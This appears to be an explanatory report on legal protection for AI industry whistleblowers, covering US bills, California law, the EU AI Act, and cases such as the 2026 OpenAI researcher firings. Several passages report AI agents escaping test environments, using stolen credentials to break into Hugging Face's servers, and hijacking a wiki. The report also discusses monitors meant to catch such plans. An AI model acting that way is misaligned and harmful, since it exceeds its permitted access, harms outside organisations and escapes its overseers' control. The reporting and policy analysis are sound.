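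S. 1792 includes the words "failure to appropriately respond", and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete them. They read the bill as requiring a worker to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. A company could point to almost any safeguard as an appropriate response. They also object that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law, so a worker who reported a breach of SB 53 might get no federal protection.

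The bill also may not fully protect workers who disclose trade secrets. It protects only "lawful" disclosures, and the immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. If a worker gives a regulator secret technical documents about a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. The worker could reply that the bill counts a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation", but Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity to cover such reports.

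A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay with interest. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

Grassley introduced S. 1792 in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a bill tracker updated in June 2026, showed no action since the referral, although 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. The House has a companion bill.

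Grassley and Coons then tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the Senate ordered their amendment, SA 6115, "to lie on the table" on 24 June. This order allowed senators to call up the amendment later but did not approve it.

A third version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft dated 2 June. Sayidali and colleagues write that, like the Senate proposals, it would protect both internal and external reporting. The draft would also license independent organisations to audit AI developers. Its section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models could displace parts of SB 53, so workers in California could gain federal protection but lose some of their existing state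 protection.

All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What critics would change

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but identify three gaps. The first is that a worker who doesn't know that a nondisclosure agreement is unenforceable may never call the regulator. If a company sued a worker for speaking, S. 1792 would help the worker, but it would not punish the company for writing the agreement. Critics want a federal ban on agreements that impede reporting, and SB 53 already has one for covered employees.

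The second gap concerns outside testers. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it leaves out unpaid academics and volunteers who look for dangerous behaviour in models. Gitau and colleagues note that it may also exclude the staff of professional evaluators, who often test a model under a partnership with the developer instead of a paid contract. The developer can't fire these people, but it can cut off their access to its models, which may be just as serious for an evaluator. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has been given access to a company's non-public system under a written agreement with the company.

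The third gap is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. S. 1792 provides double back pay but does not mention shares, and courts disagree about how to value unvested shares. Sayidali and colleagues propose naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, which would take one sentence. This seems the easiest gap to close, and there seems little reason for Congress to leave it open after OpenAI's exit agreements.

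### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. The Directive works through the national laws of the member states. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers and unpaid trainees who learn of a violation through their work, so an unpaid tester has a better chance of protection than under S. 1792.

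The EU is stricter in one respect, because it protects workers only if they have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law, not just a danger. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so ignoring a serious danger may be illegal in the EU even when it is legal in the United States.

Workers can report inside the company or go straight to a competent authority. They can also go public and keep their protection in three situations, which closely resemble the ones that Gitau and colleagues propose for the United States:

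1. They reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The three-month deadline for feedback can stretch to six months in justified cases.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or would have little prospect of success because, say, someone might destroy the evidence or the authority might be colluding with the company.

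Contracts cannot waive these rights. A worker who had reasonable grounds to think a disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

The natural authority to receive reports about general-purpose models is the European Commission's AI Office. It opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, months before the Directive covered AI Act violations. Workers can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach supporting files. The tool is encrypted and gives each worker an inbox where the office can ask questions and report progress without learning who the worker is.

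OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have their headquarters outside the EU. Most of the people who build their models can report concerns to the EU's AI Office but get little protection from EU law. For example, a researcher in San Francisco could send the office a report about a model sold in Europe, but European law probably would not help if the company fired them in California.

### One disclosure under each law

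Suppose tests at a large AI company show that its new model could plan cyberattacks causing $40 million in damage, though a criminal would have to carry them out. No law clearly forbids releasing the model, and the company publishes a summary claiming that the tests found nothing serious. One of the testers wants to report this.

The danger itself would not qualify under SB 53, because the damage is far below $1 billion and the model would be helping a human attacker instead of attacking without oversight. The false summary is more likely to qualify. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and it forbids large developers to make false statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. If the company falsely claimed to have followed its framework, the size of the possible damage would not matter. The tester should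 therefore report the false statement as well as the danger, though the company could still answer that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Section 1102.5 leads to a similar result because a violation of SB 53 is a violation of law. The section would also protect a colleague whose job did not involve safety.

S. 1792 would protect the tester more directly. A $40 million cyberattack could plausibly count as a "substantial and specific danger", and concealing the test results is good evidence that the company did not respond appropriately. If the tester worked in the EU, the relevant breach would be of the company's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Act's code of practice lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks developers should examine, so the tester would have reasonable grounds to report.

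| Recipient | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted | EU law, for a worker in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Protected if the false summary appears to break a law | Protected if the summary appears to violate SB 53 | Protected | Protected if the company appears to have breached the AI Act |
| A regulator | Same condition | Same condition; Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected | Same condition; AI Office or a national authority |
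| Congress | Same condition, at least during an inquiry | Unclear, because SB 53 does not define "federal authority" | Protected | Not a listed recipient |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only if the company appointed it to receive reports, or if the conditions for going public apply |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected under any of the three conditions above |

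In Europe, the law would probably not protect the tester for going straight to a newspaper. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports, so the tester would find it hard to argue that reporting there risked retaliation. If the model were already on sale and criminals could get the plans from it, the tester could argue that the danger was imminent. Otherwise, they would have to wait for the office to respond before going to the press.

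Reports to an outside evaluator are poorly protected in every column, because lawmakers have mostly protected reports to bodies with official powers. Until that changes, the tester's safest way to get an expert opinion is to report to an agency and suggest that it consult an evaluator.

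## What happened when insiders used each channel

### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, took the same evidence to the press and government at about the same time. She left the company in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors about harms its own researchers had found. They also sent documents to Congress and several state attorneys general. The Journal began publishing its stories in September 2021, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October.

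The newspaper got the fastest result. Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children two weeks after the paper's first story. Congress held hearings, and senators wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed 91 to 3 in July 2024. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. State attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, and more than 40 states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, two years later.

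The SEC has not announced any enforcement action over Haugen's complaints. Meta told investors that it had received government inquiries about her allegations, so officials may have looked into them and decided they had no case. The complaints may still have helped her, because reporting to the SEC gave her a claim to federal whistleblower protection that giving documents to a newspaper did not. The effects of the two channels are hard to separate, since the senators and state officials who had her documents could also read about them in the Journal.

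Facebook did not sue Haugen, but it told reporters that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. She later wrote a memoir and campaigned for regulation. Because she had already resigned, her case is weak evidence of what a current employee would risk.

Her evidence also differed from that behind most AI warnings. The documents contained the company's own research on harm to people who were already using its products, and a senator could understand a slide about teenagers' body image without technical help. Many AI insiders worry about what a future model might do. They may have a worrying test result, or only a judgement that managers are moving too fast, and there may be no victims yet. The SEC had an obvious reason to be interested in Haugen's complaints, because they concerned statements to investors. A warning that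 a model could become dangerous next year may not involve any such statement.

### Warnings without documents

On 17 September 2024 four AI insiders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. None of them released internal documents.

- Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the leading companies were seriously trying to build AI as capable as people, and that the public did not realise this.
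- William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, made the most specific disclosure. He said that for long periods at OpenAI, weaknesses in security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.
- Margaret Mitchell had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in 2021. She wanted developers to analyse and document their data and the likely uses of their systems more rigorously.
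- David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the senators not to rely on voluntary promises.

Toner and Saunders both asked for independent testing of advanced models and for whistleblower protection that applied even when no law had been broken. Toner also wanted transparency requirements and more technical expertise in government. Saunders described a serious failure in general terms and in the past tense, which shows how an insider can report a weakness without helping anyone exploit it. OpenAI is not known to have taken action against him. Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill followed eight months later, but Congress did not require independent testing.

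Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, went straight to the public. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. On 8 September Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

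In the posts that the Associated Press quotes, Coxon gave his opinion of the companies' priorities and revealed no confidential details. This avoided the trade secret problem but gave outsiders little to check, and the argument quickly turned to his motives. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon had to deny that his warning was a "marketing stunt". That motive seems unlikely, because he accused his own employer of irresponsibility while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

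Companies responded faster than Congress. On 12 September Sam Altman promised to expand outside evaluators' access to OpenAI, as Anthropic had already done. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to that summer's safety concerns, so the break-ins were partly responsible. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But The Next Web reports that he had written to the companies in August telling them to pause, so Coxon had given a bigger audience to a senator who already agreed with him. By early December Congress had passed neither a pause nor any of the whistleblower bills.

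### Two warnings to OpenAI's executives

The most serious of the July incidents was at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into its servers and look for information they needed for a task.

Two OpenAI employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who were citing The New York Times.

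The employees used the channel that companies prefer and shared nothing outside, but they apparently did not change the testing schedule. OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, and the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was a fairly easy test, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch. Even so, the result suggests that the employees had found a weakness OpenAI could have fixed.

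Their warning also failed to reach Congress through official channels. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had asked OpenAI in August about the breach. The company's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees. In a later letter, the lawmakers relied on a newspaper for what the employees had said.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, so people could monitor it for signs of dangerous plans. Wang managed safety programmes.

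Their dismissal began with a leak to the press. On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. The technique reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises what the Wall Street Journal learned about the next few weeks:

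1. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of its model designs and tried to find the source.
2. In September its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
3. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, reportedly with messages set to disappear. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.
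4. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its internal model designs, and dismissed all three.

OpenAI's public explanation was less specific. It said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link this to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

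The researchers gave their own version in posts on X and in an 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
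| Balesni | He was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any. He removed sensitive details from documents, checked with his managers, and kept board members and senior executives informed |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

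All three deny being the source for The Information. They say the article damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

The two versions contradict each other less than they seem to. Wang's email access didn't involve an evaluator, so it would fit OpenAI's statement that the problems went beyond contact with one, even if she did nothing wrong. Korbak's job required him to discuss internal matters with METR, so he and OpenAI may disagree about how much he was allowed to share rather than whether he shared anything. The versions do conflict over the model designs. OpenAI suspected a leak to Greenblatt, but the researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

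OpenAI has published no evidence that would settle this. Many people routinely use disappearing messages, so they do not prove a leak, but they also erase the record that could have cleared the researchers. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public, but its silence leaves outsiders to choose between the company's account and that of its former employees.

OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

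The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and state clearly how staff may work with safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) criticises the timing of the dismissals, which came two days after OpenAI's president signed a voluntary White House accord under which companies would work with independent auditors or evaluators.

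In a letter dated 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

That label may not fit, because none of the three says they reported wrongdoing or danger to METR or Greenblatt. They describe the contact as ordinary work with outside experts.

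### An evaluator is neither a regulator nor the public

Outside evaluators can keep what a worker shows them confidential, which a newspaper would not. But they are not public officials, and they usually need the company's consent to get access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days to examine its internal records, and people in the field criticised the company for allowing so little time.

The evaluators' findings still reached officials. METR published its report on 26 August. When OpenAI replied to questions from members of Congress, it referred them partly to METR's and Redwood's assessments, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar. An evaluator can therefore supply facts that a legislature lacks the staff to uncover, but these evaluators could do so only because the company had given them access.

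Because OpenAI had given permission, a conversation between Korbak and METR was part of an investigation the company could take credit for, but the same conversation could be misconduct if the company hadn't approved it. An employee answering questions may say more than the company permits without noticing, especially if the company is still writing the rules.

Nolan quotes a post about the firings by Charlie Bullock, co-author of the legal guide to AI whistleblower legislation. Bullock said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to external safety organisations, and that there probably should not be one. He did not defend the firings, and said he would reserve judgement until he knew what the three had shared and with whom.

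Bullock's view is reasonable for disclosures to any safety organisation a worker chooses, because the worker might choose badly and the organisation might have no duty to keep the secret. It is less persuasive when the company has hired an evaluator to look into the same matter. If an employee tells that evaluator that managers have left something out, the secret goes to people the company had already chosen to trust. A law could protect disclosures to such an evaluator without letting workers send model designs to anyone they like.

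### Whether authorities act on AI safety information

Around 1 October 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and the risks of its models. The state sued on 16 November. It described the Hugging Face attack as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

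The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic without needing a new AI safety statute. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

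No insider report is publicly known to have prompted any of this. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced a breach, and that outside investigators discovered another incident, in which agents hijacked a German-language wiki. According to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in August about its agents' escape, after the company had disclosed it.

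California keeps whistleblower reports to its Attorney General largely confidential, so if an insider's report led to the subpoena, the public would probably not have heard about it. The absence of a known report is therefore only weak evidence that insiders stayed silent or that officials ignored them.

Both agencies acted after AI agents had broken into real computers, when there were victims and the companies had admitted what happened. No American agency is publicly known to have intervened because an AI worker warned it about a danger that had not yet materialised. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring might have prompted such an intervention if they had gone to the Attorney General in the spring. But SB 53 might not have protected them, because poor monitoring during tests is not obviously a catastrophic risk.

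Congress had done less by August, when The Next Web found that it had sent letters and requested a briefing but had held no hearing and issued no subpoena. Companies can easily give incomplete answers to letters. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complained that neither company had provided the transparency that members had asked for.

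### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

AI has had too few whistleblowers to show any pattern, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 older cases, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded facts under 58 headings. Where they could not establish a fact in every case, they gave a range.

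| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported first inside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their final report outside it | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

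Beri and Baker included only whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. Almost all of them had moral motives, but a third also had a grudge, so a grudge is a poor reason to dismiss a warning. This is relevant to the attacks on Coxon.

The move from inside to outside reporting is harder to interpret. An employee whose manager fixes a problem after a private report does not end up on a list of famous whistleblowers, so the sample would lean towards outside reports even if internal channels usually worked. Beri and Baker point out that another study, without the same bias towards fame, found a similar move to outside reporting. But "outside" includes both regulators and newspapers, so the figures do not show which was more effective or more dangerous for the worker.

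The retaliation figure has the same weakness, and it also comes from a small sample. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation (the bottom of the range) would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. The low share who sought anonymity is probably misleading too, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous. The sample also includes nobody who stayed silent, so there is no good way to tell what makes people speak up.

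Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI. They want it to:

- pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, at least as generous as the SEC's 10–30%, with penalties large enough to deter companies
- forbid retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence
- accept anonymous reports and protect its computers against intruders
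- employ enough staff to sort good reports from bad ones
- publicise itself, earn workers' trust, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation

The advice about money rests mostly on other research and the SEC's record, because only four of the 30 insiders used a legal process that could have paid them. The advice about staffing is easier to defend. Critics of the SEC's programme say it has 30 to 50 people to handle tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office with the same ratio of staff to tips would struggle to spot an urgent warning.

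One person in the sample, David Lochridge, resembles a worried AI researcher more closely than Haugen does, because he warned of a disaster that had not happened yet. In 2018 he told his employer, OceanGate, that it had not properly tested the hull of its Titan submersible. OceanGate fired him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which passed his safety concerns to the Coast Guard, and OceanGate sued him for disclosing confidential information. The two sides settled that year and he dropped his complaint. In June 2023 the Titan imploded and killed all five people aboard. Coast Guard investigators concluded in 2025 that the two agencies had missed a chance to intervene early, because the workplace safety agency was slow to investigate and the agencies coordinated poorly.
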